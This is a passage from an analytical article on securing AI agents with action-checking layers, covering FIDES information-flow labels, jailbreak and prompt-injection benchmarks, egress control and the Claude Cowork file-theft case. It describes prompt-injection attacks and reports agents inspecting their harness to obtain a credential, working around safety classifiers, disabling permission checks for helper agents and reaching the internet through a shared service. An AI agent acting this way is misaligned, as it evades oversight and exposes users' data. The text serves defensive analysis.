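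Middleware has difficulty meeting the first requirement because it intercepts only the calls that pass through the framework. If the policy allows a coding agent to run a test script, the middleware checks the request to run it, but the script can then open files and contact servers without further tool calls. grith, which supervises requests to the operating system, would score those actions separately. Similarly, the toolkit checks an agent's request to subscribe to a live data feed but not the messages that arrive afterwards.

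The second requirement is difficult because, as Siddique explains, the toolkit runs in the same process as the agent. Microsoft encountered this problem with its first design for Azure SRE Agent, an agent that helps operate cloud services. That design kept the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine. Microsoft reports that a policy check in such a design can inspect a command before it runs, but the agent can also inspect the check and then change it, shut it down or bypass it. In an early test, the agent used what it found in its harness to obtain a credential.

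This danger depends on the agent's tools. The support agent can only query a database and post messages, so it has no obvious way to alter the middleware, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. A coding agent that can run arbitrary programs may be able to rewrite the middleware's files.

The toolkit does better on the third requirement, at least in part. The new policy engine always gives the same verdict for the same rules and information, which makes it easier to test. But the harness must also report the action accurately and enforce the verdict, so people have to verify that code too, and the toolkit has adapters for more than 20 frameworks. If a policy relies on a classifier or a language model for evidence, nobody can verify that part in the way Anderson had in mind.

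mosiddi's post calls the toolkit "the kernel" for AI agents. It also sorts agents into four "rings", named after the privilege levels of a processor. An agent with a trust score below 400 out of 1,000 may only read data, and it needs 900 for full access. But a processor enforces its privilege levels in hardware, which ordinary programs can't alter. The toolkit enforces its rings in software that may share a process with the agent. Microsoft's limitations page is more modest and describes the toolkit as application middleware, not isolation by the operating system or hardware. It recommends running agents in containers with network restrictions as well.

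### Moving the check out of the agent's reach

One way to protect the policy engine is to run it separately. mosiddi describes a Kubernetes setup in which the agent runs in one container and the toolkit in another beside it, so code in the agent's container can't simply edit the toolkit's files.

Separation makes tampering harder, but it doesn't ensure that every action goes through the check. If the agent's container still holds the Slack token and can connect to Slack, a program running there can post a message without going through the toolkit. The deployer has to remove the token or block the connection, which requires controls outside the toolkit.

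The Azure SRE Agent team redesigned its product so that the harness runs in a trusted environment, while the tools and the code that the model writes run in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Programs in that machine never receive real credentials. They get a placeholder that works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, and a proxy outside the machine replaces it with a real credential as the request leaves. The machine can contact only approved destinations.

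The team still found gaps. The agent could take an action blocked through one tool by using another route that skipped the check, until the team closed that route. Isolation also doesn't determine whether a permitted action is wise. In production, the team lets the agent read data freely, requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions. A similar policy for the support agent would send each Slack message to a person for approval. That person could catch the customer list, but staff would also have to approve every harmless update, and according to Microsoft's threat model, people make unsafe decisions under time pressure.

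### Tracking where information goes

Information-flow control can stop the leak without asking a person about every message. It labels data and keeps the labels attached as the agent works, so a decision about one action can depend on what the agent has already read. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES, the company's version, in Agent Framework in May.

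FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or user identity, which covers the most sensitive data, such as passwords. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. One untrusted document therefore makes the agent's whole context untrusted, and one private document makes it private. Before a tool runs, FIDES compares the context's labels with the limits the developer set for that tool.

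Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code project. An attacker submits a report containing an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The developer has limited the comment tool to public data.

| What the agent tries to do | Decision | Context labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the attacker's bug report | Allow | Untrusted, public |
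| Read the file of secrets | Allow | Untrusted, private |
| Post the secrets as a comment | Refuse, or ask a person | Untrusted, private |

FIDES blocks the last step, posting the comment, because the context is private and the comment would be public. This works even if the model follows the planted instruction completely, so FIDES doesn't need to recognise the instruction.

The same method handles the customer list. If the database tool labels its results as private and the Slack tool accepts only public data for public channels, FIDES blocks the post. The agent can still post updates when it hasn't read anything private. In the earlier notation, P(aₙ) becomes P(aₙ, L), where L is the combined label of everything the agent has read so far.

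Labels can also list the people who may read something. Microsoft's researchers give an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people who could read both may see what it writes:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

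The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. Nobody has attacked the agent here, so even a perfect prompt injection detector wouldn't have prevented the leak.

By default, FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the main model. The main model receives a reference to the text, and a second model with no tools reads and summarises it. Planted instructions might mislead the second model, but it can't act on them.

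All of this depends on accurate labels. When a developer forgets to label a tool's output, FIDES treats it as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this default as secure. Treating the output as untrusted helps guard against planted instructions, but treating it as public can expose secrets. If nobody labels the database tool, the customer list counts as public, and a limit on confidential data won't stop the agent from posting it to Slack. A separate rule that the Slack tool must refuse untrusted contexts would still block the post, if the developer has set one.

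Labels can also be wrong because they describe where data is stored, not who wrote it. GitHub's tool server can label everything in a private code repository as private and trusted. If a company copies bug reports from a public web form into a private repository, the server would presumably label a stranger's text as trusted.

FIDES is also still experimental, and Microsoft's documentation describes it as available only for the Python version of Agent Framework. The Agent Governance Toolkit's new policy engine can use labels too, but according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the surrounding software has to track where data came from and supply the labels, so installing the engine alone doesn't provide information-flow tracking.

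The ticket example is difficult even if every label is correct. The ticket comes from a stranger, so it is untrusted, and so is everything the agent does after reading it. If the developer forbids the agent to edit code in an untrusted context, FIDES blocks the planted login change but also the genuine bug fix, because both come from the same ticket. The developer could instead approve such edits by hand, but they would then have to review every fix that starts with a public ticket and notice when one also changes the login page.

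## Why jailbreaks are left to the model provider

Just as a policy can limit a prompt injection without detecting it, it can limit a jailbroken agent without detecting the jailbreak. This is the core of the case for putting jailbreaks out of scope. The full argument has three premises:

1. Only the model provider can retrain the model to refuse.
2. Software outside the model sees text and tool calls, but not what happens inside the model.
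3. A check on actions works the same way whatever caused the action.

The first two premises support the view that the provider is better placed to prevent jailbreaks, and the third supports the view that the layer can do its job without preventing them. The argument is strongest for a company that rents a closed model from a large provider and worries mainly about what the agent does to the company's systems.

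### What the provider can do

A deployer who discovers a jailbreak can report it, rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model, but can't train a closed model to resist it. The model's provider can, and this training has become partly automated. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed its training methods again for the next generation. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

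Providers also have information an outside layer lacks. OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more cautiously. An attack spread over many conversations may therefore be easier for the provider to detect than for a layer that sees one task at a time.

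EU policy on misuse also focuses on model providers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the EU's AI Act contains fairly little on malicious misuse of agents, while the voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against it.

Application developers can't retrain the model, but they can influence it through the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application puts ahead of the user's messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Developers can also run their own classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. These measures reduce the number of successful jailbreaks but don't reliably prevent them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s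 system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden."

"The provider handles jailbreaks" can also mean different things for the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block tasks such as writing exploits, and an older model answers instead. A security firm that moves its agent from Fable to Mythos loses some of the protection that the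 threat model for its action-checking layer may assume.

### When the provider has published the weights

The provider of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. The first two premises fail for such models, because the deployer can retrain the model and read its activations.

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can also badly damage a model's safety training with very few examples, as Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) note in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may do this by accident, and the provider would never find out.

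When a bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's provider can't monitor it because the prompts never reach the provider. No provider-run classifier screens them, and nobody outside the bank watches for suspicious accounts. If the bank's action-checking layer leaves jailbreaks to the provider, it relies on a party whose involvement ended when it published the weights. The bank has to do the provider's part itself, including retesting the model's refusals after each round of fine-tuning. If the bank rents the open-weight model from a hosting company instead, that company could screen the prompts, but the bank would have to ask whether it does.

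### Harm that no action check catches

The AWS and SANS specialists strongly support the third premise. They write, "The model is never the control," and call default-deny on tool calls, which Microsoft's strict mode uses, the most critical design pattern for securing agents. Default-deny works just as well when the model misbehaves or the prompt contains an attack.

Blocking actions at the safety layer only helps if the harm requires one of those actions. If a user jailbreaks a model into writing working malware in its reply, the text itself is the harm, and the layer has no tool call to check. The developer could add a filter for replies, but it would have to detect dangerous text, which the provider's classifiers also try to do, with more information.

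An attacker can also use actions that the policy permits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case that an outside researcher reported in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The product blocked connections to unapproved sites but had to allow Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to run. Hidden instructions in a file got the agent to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox had worked perfectly even though the data was taken.

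Another problem is that jailbreaks often harm people outside the company. Company policies tend to protect the company's own databases and accounts. An employee might get a coding agent to build spyware without touching any of these, so a layer that enforces the company's policy could allow every step.

Anthropic's system card gives some idea of how much a model's own refusals help. Testers gave models in Claude Code 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software for covert monitoring, and ran each one ten times without the extra safeguards that may apply in the product. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. In a separate test of 112 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, Opus 5 refused more often, at 93.75% compared with 85.71% for Mythos 5.1. Because neither model refused every time, deployers have reason to write rules about harm to outsiders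 too, such as limits on which systems a coding agent may scan.

### Jailbreak, injection or misuse

The argument for excluding jailbreaks doesn't automatically cover prompt injection, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. The programmer Simon Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on language models. Under his definition, the weakness is in the application. Its developer decided to let the model read strangers' text while it had access to private data or powerful tools. The provider can make the model more resistant but can't undo that decision.

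In Anthropic's article on containment, misuse covers any case where a user directs an agent to do something harmful, whether from malice or carelessness. It doesn't always require a jailbreak, since the model may detect nothing wrong with the request. Anthropic separates misuse from attacks by outsiders and from model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories:

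| Case | Who wrote the harmful instruction | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee disguises a request for malware as fiction | The employee | Jailbreak, and also misuse |
| An employee tells the agent to delete a colleague's files, and the model sees no problem | The employee | Misuse |
| A bug report tells a coding agent to weaken the login page | A stranger | Prompt injection |
| A web page uses a fictional story to make a browsing agent write malware | A stranger | Prompt injection that carries a jailbreak |
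| An employee pastes in a stranger's instructions without understanding them | A stranger | Direct prompt injection through a deceived user |
| An agent breaks out of its sandbox to finish an ordinary task | Nobody | Model misbehaviour |

The provider's refusals matter most in the first case, because the provider's own rules forbid the result. They may not prevent the second, where the request would be fine if the employee owned the files, because only the deployer knows who owns them. The model may also have no general rule to apply in the bug-report case, since developers change login pages every day.

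The maker of a safety layer needs to define "jailbreak" when excluding it from the layer's scope. If the term includes prompt injection, the exclusion may remove the main reason to install the layer. Software projects also disagree about whether an injection counts as a vulnerability, so a deployer can't infer the meaning from common usage.

### The deceived user

The case of the employee who pastes in a stranger's instructions comes from a controlled exercise at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a message that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

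The attack succeeded because the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own message. Anthropic's defences in and around the model check for content that conflicts with the user's intent, so a classifier had no conflict to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor who received the same instructions would have followed them too.

It concluded that only limits on the environment work in this situation. Egress control can block the transfer regardless of who seems to want it, and file restrictions can stop the agent from accessing the credentials.

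The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how many employees would fall for such a message or how Claude would respond to other prompts. But Anthropic's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, because even a model that refused half the time would leave the credentials badly exposed.

An action-checking layer could help if it enforced the same kind of limit, such as a rule that the agent may never open credential files. Asking the employee for approval would help much less, because the employee already believed the task was legitimate. Users also tend to approve requests: in Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Approval from a second person, who hadn't read the message, would be a better check.

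After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The text had been a direct injection when the employee entered it, but it would become an indirect one if an agent found it in the channel. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### How often attacks succeed

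If the maker of a safety layer relies on the model provider to resist attacks, the deployer needs to know how well the provider resists them. Most published figures for agents concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

Older figures are especially suspect. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The earlier tests had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks that weren't tailored to them.

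Since then, providers have begun using adaptive attacks in their own work, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, for example. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its system card to explain why fixed collections of known attacks can give false confidence, and it now reports results from an attacker that improves through practice.

The models have also become better at resisting attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from the security firm Gray Swan for Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. For Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, Anthropic's article on containment gives attack success rates of about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

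The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.001 and k = 100, the formula gives about 9.5%, somewhat more than the 5 to 6% that Anthropic reports. For Opus 4.5, it predicts over 99% after 100 attempts, against a measured 63%. The formula probably overestimates because attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios resist almost every attempt, while others fail repeatedly. A deployer whose agent resembles one of the weak scenarios could do much worse than the average.

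Even a low attack success rate can produce regular failures at scale. If an agent reads 1,000 tickets, each containing an attack with a 0.1% chance of success, it will follow one of them on average. Anthropic's system card makes a similar point about email, where an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes.

For newer models, the best-documented comparison is the indirect prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. It uses attacks from public competitions that worked on several models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds.

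| Model | Benchmark | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.4% / 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | 15 | 9.2% |
| Most other providers' models | Gray Swan | 15 | 24–53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 5 | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 5 | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
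| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | PromptArmor | 5 | 51.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor | 5 | 91.4% |

Claude models do best on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Google's newest models do best on PromptArmor's. The benchmarks used different model versions and attacks, and PromptArmor's margins of error are wide enough that its top few models may not differ much. But both show very large gaps between providers, so leaving jailbreaks to the provider may be reckless for an agent built on one model even if it is sensible for the same agent built on another.

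The figures also go out of date when the attacks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a launch result of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The 4.8% in the table comes from a later edition of the benchmark, to which Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios.

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can practise on the exact test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Anthropic considers this test far more generous to the attacker than real life, where attackers usually can't rehearse against their target and risk detection if they keep trying. When Anthropic turned on its probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before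 the model acts on them, the rates fell to 12.80% and 18.21%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and in all 40 for Opus 5.

Those tests also showed that a safeguard against misuse can affect protection against injections. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the coding test went to Opus 4.8, and they accounted for every successful attack, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the classifier may have sent the most hostile requests to Opus 4.8. Still, a deployer who chose Fable 5.1 for its robustness would often have been relying on another model.

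In OpenAI's own tests, indirect prompt injections succeeded more often than direct ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections were therefore nearly 300 times as likely to succeed (2.87% against 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern for the previous generation. A deployer who saw only the direct figure would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads email.

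Some providers have published very few test results. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested injection in four kinds of agent task, OpenAI tested one kind with known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has released more since then. Without such results, or an outside test such as PromptArmor's, the deployer has no measurements to support the assumption that the provider can handle attacks.

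### What the exclusion can cover

The maker of an action-checking layer can reasonably leave jailbreak prevention for a closed model to the model's provider, which has better tools for it. A second-rate jailbreak detector in the layer might mostly add false alarms. But the layer's guarantees must still hold after a jailbreak, so assumption A in the contract described earlier must not include "nobody has jailbroken the model". Otherwise, the guarantees would not apply in one of the situations where the deployer needs them most.

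Developers can build the assumption into a design without writing it down. They might put a spending limit in the system prompt, or let the agent classify its own actions as safe or risky. They might use a second language model to judge each action, but show it the same text that misled the first. These controls may be useful, but an attacker who controls the model's input can influence all of them. A spending limit enforced by ordinary code in the payment tool doesn't have this weakness.

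Wibowo and Polyzos divide the work similarly. They leave attacks on the model's internals, such as tampering with its weights, out of their survey, but still tell developers to build external guardrails in case the model fails.

Model misbehaviour gives makers of safety layers another reason not to rely on the model to cooperate. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. A safety layer that depends on the agent to leave its checks in place could fail in such cases without any jailbreak.

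One way to test a layer is to imagine replacing the model with an attacker's program that can request any tool call in any order. The layer's maker can promise whatever the layer would still prevent, without relying on the model provider. For the support agent, a layer that checks each call separately would still prevent deletions but not the customer-list leak. The maker can't dismiss that leak as an excluded jailbreak, because the company's policy allows both of the calls that cause it.

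## Why network attacks are left to the infrastructure operator

Makers of action-checking layers usually leave "network attacks" to whoever runs the machines and networks, but the phrase covers three different problems. An attacker may intercept or redirect the agent's connections. An attacker may also overload a service the agent needs, or get into one that outsiders should not be able to reach. Finally, the agent itself may send data to the wrong place.

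| Problem | Established control | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider intercepts or redirects a connection | Encryption in transit, with proof of the server's identity | The two ends of the connection, or the infrastructure operator inside a company's network |
| An outsider overloads a service or reaches a private one | Rate limits, firewalls and segmentation, which divides a network into parts with few routes between them | The cloud company or IT department |
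| The agent sends data where it shouldn't | Egress control | The infrastructure operator, using a list of destinations that the deployer approves |

The case for leaving the work to others is strongest for intercepted connections and weakest for data that the agent sends.

### Intercepted connections

Suppose the developer in the ticket example is working from a hotel, and an attacker controls the hotel's Wi-Fi. When the laptop looks up the model provider's address, the attacker answers with the address of their own server, and the harness connects to it. TLS requires the server to present a certificate that a trusted authority has signed for the provider's name. The attacker can't do this, so the harness drops the connection. If the attacker instead passes the traffic on to the real provider and listens in, they get only encrypted data.

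An action-checking layer can add little protection against network attacks, because it checks the agent's proposed actions, not whether someone is intercepting the traffic. Its maker still relies on the harness to verify certificates, and developers sometimes turn verification off to get rid of an error message. A careful exclusion of network attacks would state the assumption that certificates are verified.

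TLS lets the two ends of a connection communicate without trusting anyone in between, so an infrastructure operator such as a hotel doesn't have to do anything to prevent interception. The operator matters more inside a company's own network, where programs may exchange unencrypted data because everyone considers the network private. Podala Narasimha recommends mutual TLS for traffic between agents, gateways and tool servers. Each side then has to present a certificate, so a tool server can reject a program that impersonates the agent. A service mesh, software that manages connections between a company's programs, can supply the certificates so that the author of each tool doesn't have to.

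### Overloaded and exposed services

An attacker can stop an agent from working by sending its server more requests than it can answer. Software on that server can refuse the requests only after they arrive, when they may already have filled the connection. The company that runs the network can discard them before they reach the server. An action-checking layer may have its own rate limit, like the 100 calls a minute in Microsoft's example. That limit applies to the agent's tool calls, so it can restrain a runaway agent but can't stop outsiders from flooding the server.

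Exposed services are a more common problem. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, which its owner operates through a control panel in a web browser. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 21,639 installations that anyone could reach over the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of them still required a token before showing anything.

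Later counts are higher. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 installations in its first 24 hours of scanning, and judged 35.4% of those it observed vulnerable to attacks that let an intruder run programs on the machine. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) cites a Censys count of 85,478 control panels on 7 April. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reported more than 54,000 from Censys's October study, but cautioned that the findings don't establish how many an attacker could exploit. The numbers depend on the date and on what each scan counts as an installation.

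MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, described a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels in January. Through them, the researcher could read credentials for connected applications and take control of the agent. An action-checking layer might limit what the agent does next, but it couldn't stop an intruder from using the copied credentials on another computer.

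OpenClaw's gateway, which receives these connections, has also had many flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, of which 121 concerned the gateway.

Researchers disagree about how much of the exposure is OpenClaw's fault. SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network by default, according to Techzine, while Censys found that it accepts them only from the machine it runs on. Both could be right, because OpenClaw's container images have a more open default than its ordinary installations. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, attributes the exposure to misconfigured containers, cloud hosting and deliberate choices by users.

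Leaving exposure to "the infrastructure operator" doesn't help much in these cases, because the operator is often the user. Censys found that at least 30% of the installations were on Alibaba's cloud, although it warned that its view of the internet may have inflated that share. A cloud company runs the network, but the customer who rents a server usually decides which connections the server accepts. Someone who installs a personal assistant on a rented server has therefore taken on, perhaps unknowingly, a job that a large company would give to its IT department.

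Tool servers have the same problem. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 publicly reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026. The protocol doesn't require a login by default, and 687 of the services advertised control over a system, such as running commands on it. A company can avoid this by refusing all connections to its agents and tool servers except the few they need, as Podala Narasimha recommends.

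### Traffic that skips the check

Action-checking middleware can't fully control egress. It can check an agent's action of sending a file to a server, but the agent can also start programs that open their own connections, which bypass the middleware.

The layer's maker could try to catch this traffic with a proxy, a program that forwards other programs' requests and can refuse some of them. Standard settings direct programs to the proxy. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide to running its coding agent, notes that most common tools follow these settings but some connect directly. The web-request function in Node.js ignores the settings by default, and a program that the agent writes could ignore them too.

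Whoever runs the network can force an agent's traffic through a proxy by removing every other route. Anthropic's guide describes a container with no network access except a link to a proxy outside it. In a rented data centre, the operator can place the agent on a private network with no internet gateway and block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings then fails to connect. The best argument for leaving egress control out of an action-checking layer is that a layer inside the application cannot remove routes.

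An agent's maker can still ship this kind of control, provided the operating system enforces it. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, blocks network access by default and limits where programs can write. Anthropic reports that users saw 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox, since the agent could do more inside the boundary without asking.

Operators can also overlook routes to the internet, because a service the agent is allowed to use may have its own outside connection. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test reached the internet through a shared internal service and broke into systems at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

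Even a proxy that handles all the traffic may be able to inspect little of it, because most web traffic is encrypted and the proxy has access to the name of the destination but not the request. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox relies on the name that the program supplies, and according to the guide, a program may be able to give an approved name while reaching a different host. A stricter proxy can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The operator first has to install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment, and the proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including passwords and prompts.

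### The Claude Cowork case

The theft of files from Claude Cowork got past the kind of egress control the guide recommends. The agent's programs ran in a virtual machine that had access only to the folders the user chose to share. Willison (2026) explained that Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains partly to protect users against planted instructions that steal data.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could exploit Anthropic's own service being on that list. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's API key (a string that tells the service which customer's account to use), and the agent used it to upload the user's files. The proxy checked the destination but not the key, so it let the files through, including loan documents with partial social security numbers.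 Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, had already found the flaw in the Claude chat product, which can also run code. According to his post *Claude Pirate*, he reported it on 25 October 2025, and within an hour Anthropic closed the report as out of scope because it considered the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and blamed the default network settings. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and that it shouldn't have closed this one. The flaw was still there when Cowork came out in January.

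Both diagnoses were partly right. The model shouldn't have followed the planted instructions, and the network filter shouldn't have let the files go to a stranger's account. Either fix would have stopped this attack, which made it easy to blame the other part of the system. But no provider can guarantee that a model will never follow planted instructions, so only a fix to the filter could rule out this route.

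Anthropic had also left part of the job to users. It warned them to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection" and to keep sensitive files away from Cowork. PromptArmor, quoting Willison, objected that this was unfair to people who aren't programmers. The objection seems right, especially for a product that Anthropic promoted for organising files on a user's desktop.

### What an allowlist permits

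An allowlist lists the destinations a filter lets through. Anthropic had thought of Cowork's allowlist as a list of domains that were safe to contact. After the incident, it concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use every function available at every domain on it.

To put this more formally, let h₁ to hₙ be the allowed hosts, and let F(h) be everything that host h will do for anyone with an account there. A filter that checks only destinations lets the agent use

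F(h₁) ∪ F(h₂) ∪ … ∪ F(hₙ)

Anthropic's service answered the user's prompts, which Cowork needed, but it also stored files for any customer whose key came with the request. The list had only one entry for both functions, so nobody could edit it to allow the first and forbid the second.

This applies to any service where strangers can open accounts. If a company lets its coding agent reach a code host, the agent can also upload data to an attacker's project there unless something checks the account. Embrace The Red suspected that other domains on the chat product's default list, which included GitHub, might permit similar thefts. Even a short allowlist can be unsafe, so a deployer reviewing one needs to ask what an outsider could receive through each service, as well as whether the company behind it is trustworthy.

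### Why the fix went inside the virtual machine

Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's eventual fix follows the same idea. A new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic and passes only those that carry the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, which could have been another way to get data out.

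A customer's IT department would have had trouble making this check. On the office network, uploads to the user's account and to the attacker's account both appear as encrypted traffic to the same approved service. Even if the department decrypted the traffic, it would see two valid keys and still need to know which one belonged to the session.

Anthropic's servers could read the requests, but they couldn't identify the upload as an attack either. The attacker's key was genuine, and customers routinely upload files to their own accounts. Anthropic explains that its servers can't tell whether a request comes from Cowork or from another program that uses the service. Only the virtual machine had the information to link this upload to a particular user's session.

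The end-to-end argument predicts this result, since the network has no information about whose work the agent is doing. The infrastructure operator can route all traffic through one exit, but the application developer has to help decide which traffic to allow. A threat model that assigns all "data exfiltration" to the network omits the developer's share of the responsibility.

The drawback of putting the proxy inside the virtual machine is that it sits closer to the programs it has to restrain. Anthropic notes that some of the machine's protections sit outside it and would survive if the agent took full control of the system inside, but others would not. Such an agent could presumably interfere with the new proxy. If the only remaining filter checked destinations, the earlier theft would work again.

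Anthropic also found that the virtual-machine software and other widely used isolation tools had held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself had failed. The new proxy is also custom software, so deployers have reason to want outside testing of it.

### What isolation hides from the customer

The virtual machine caused a different problem for companies that wanted to install Cowork. Many of them monitor staff laptops with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches programs for signs of an attack and can raise an alarm or stop them. Their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. The isolation that confined the agent also blocked the monitoring software, so everything in the virtual machine appeared to the EDR as one opaque process.

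Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators export event logs from Cowork and read them afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. The logs also depend on Cowork recording the right things, whereas endpoint detection and response (EDR) software gives the customer an independent view. They may reveal little about a theft that uses permitted functions. Anthropic points out that when planted instructions make an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

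More isolation is therefore not always better for the deployer. Anthropic's Cowork originally ran local tool servers inside the virtual machine, but this made them harder to audit and sometimes stopped them from working, so Anthropic moved them onto the user's computer. Administrators can now inspect them like other software and decide which ones to permit, but the servers run without the virtual machine's protection.

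A customer can also lose monitoring without noticing. In the earlier table of three components, the IT department doesn't inspect uploads because it assumes that software on the laptop does. If that software is the company's EDR, the assumption stops being true for any work an employee moves into Cowork, even though the network, the EDR and the department's threat model haven't changed.

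## Why physical security is left to whoever holds the machine

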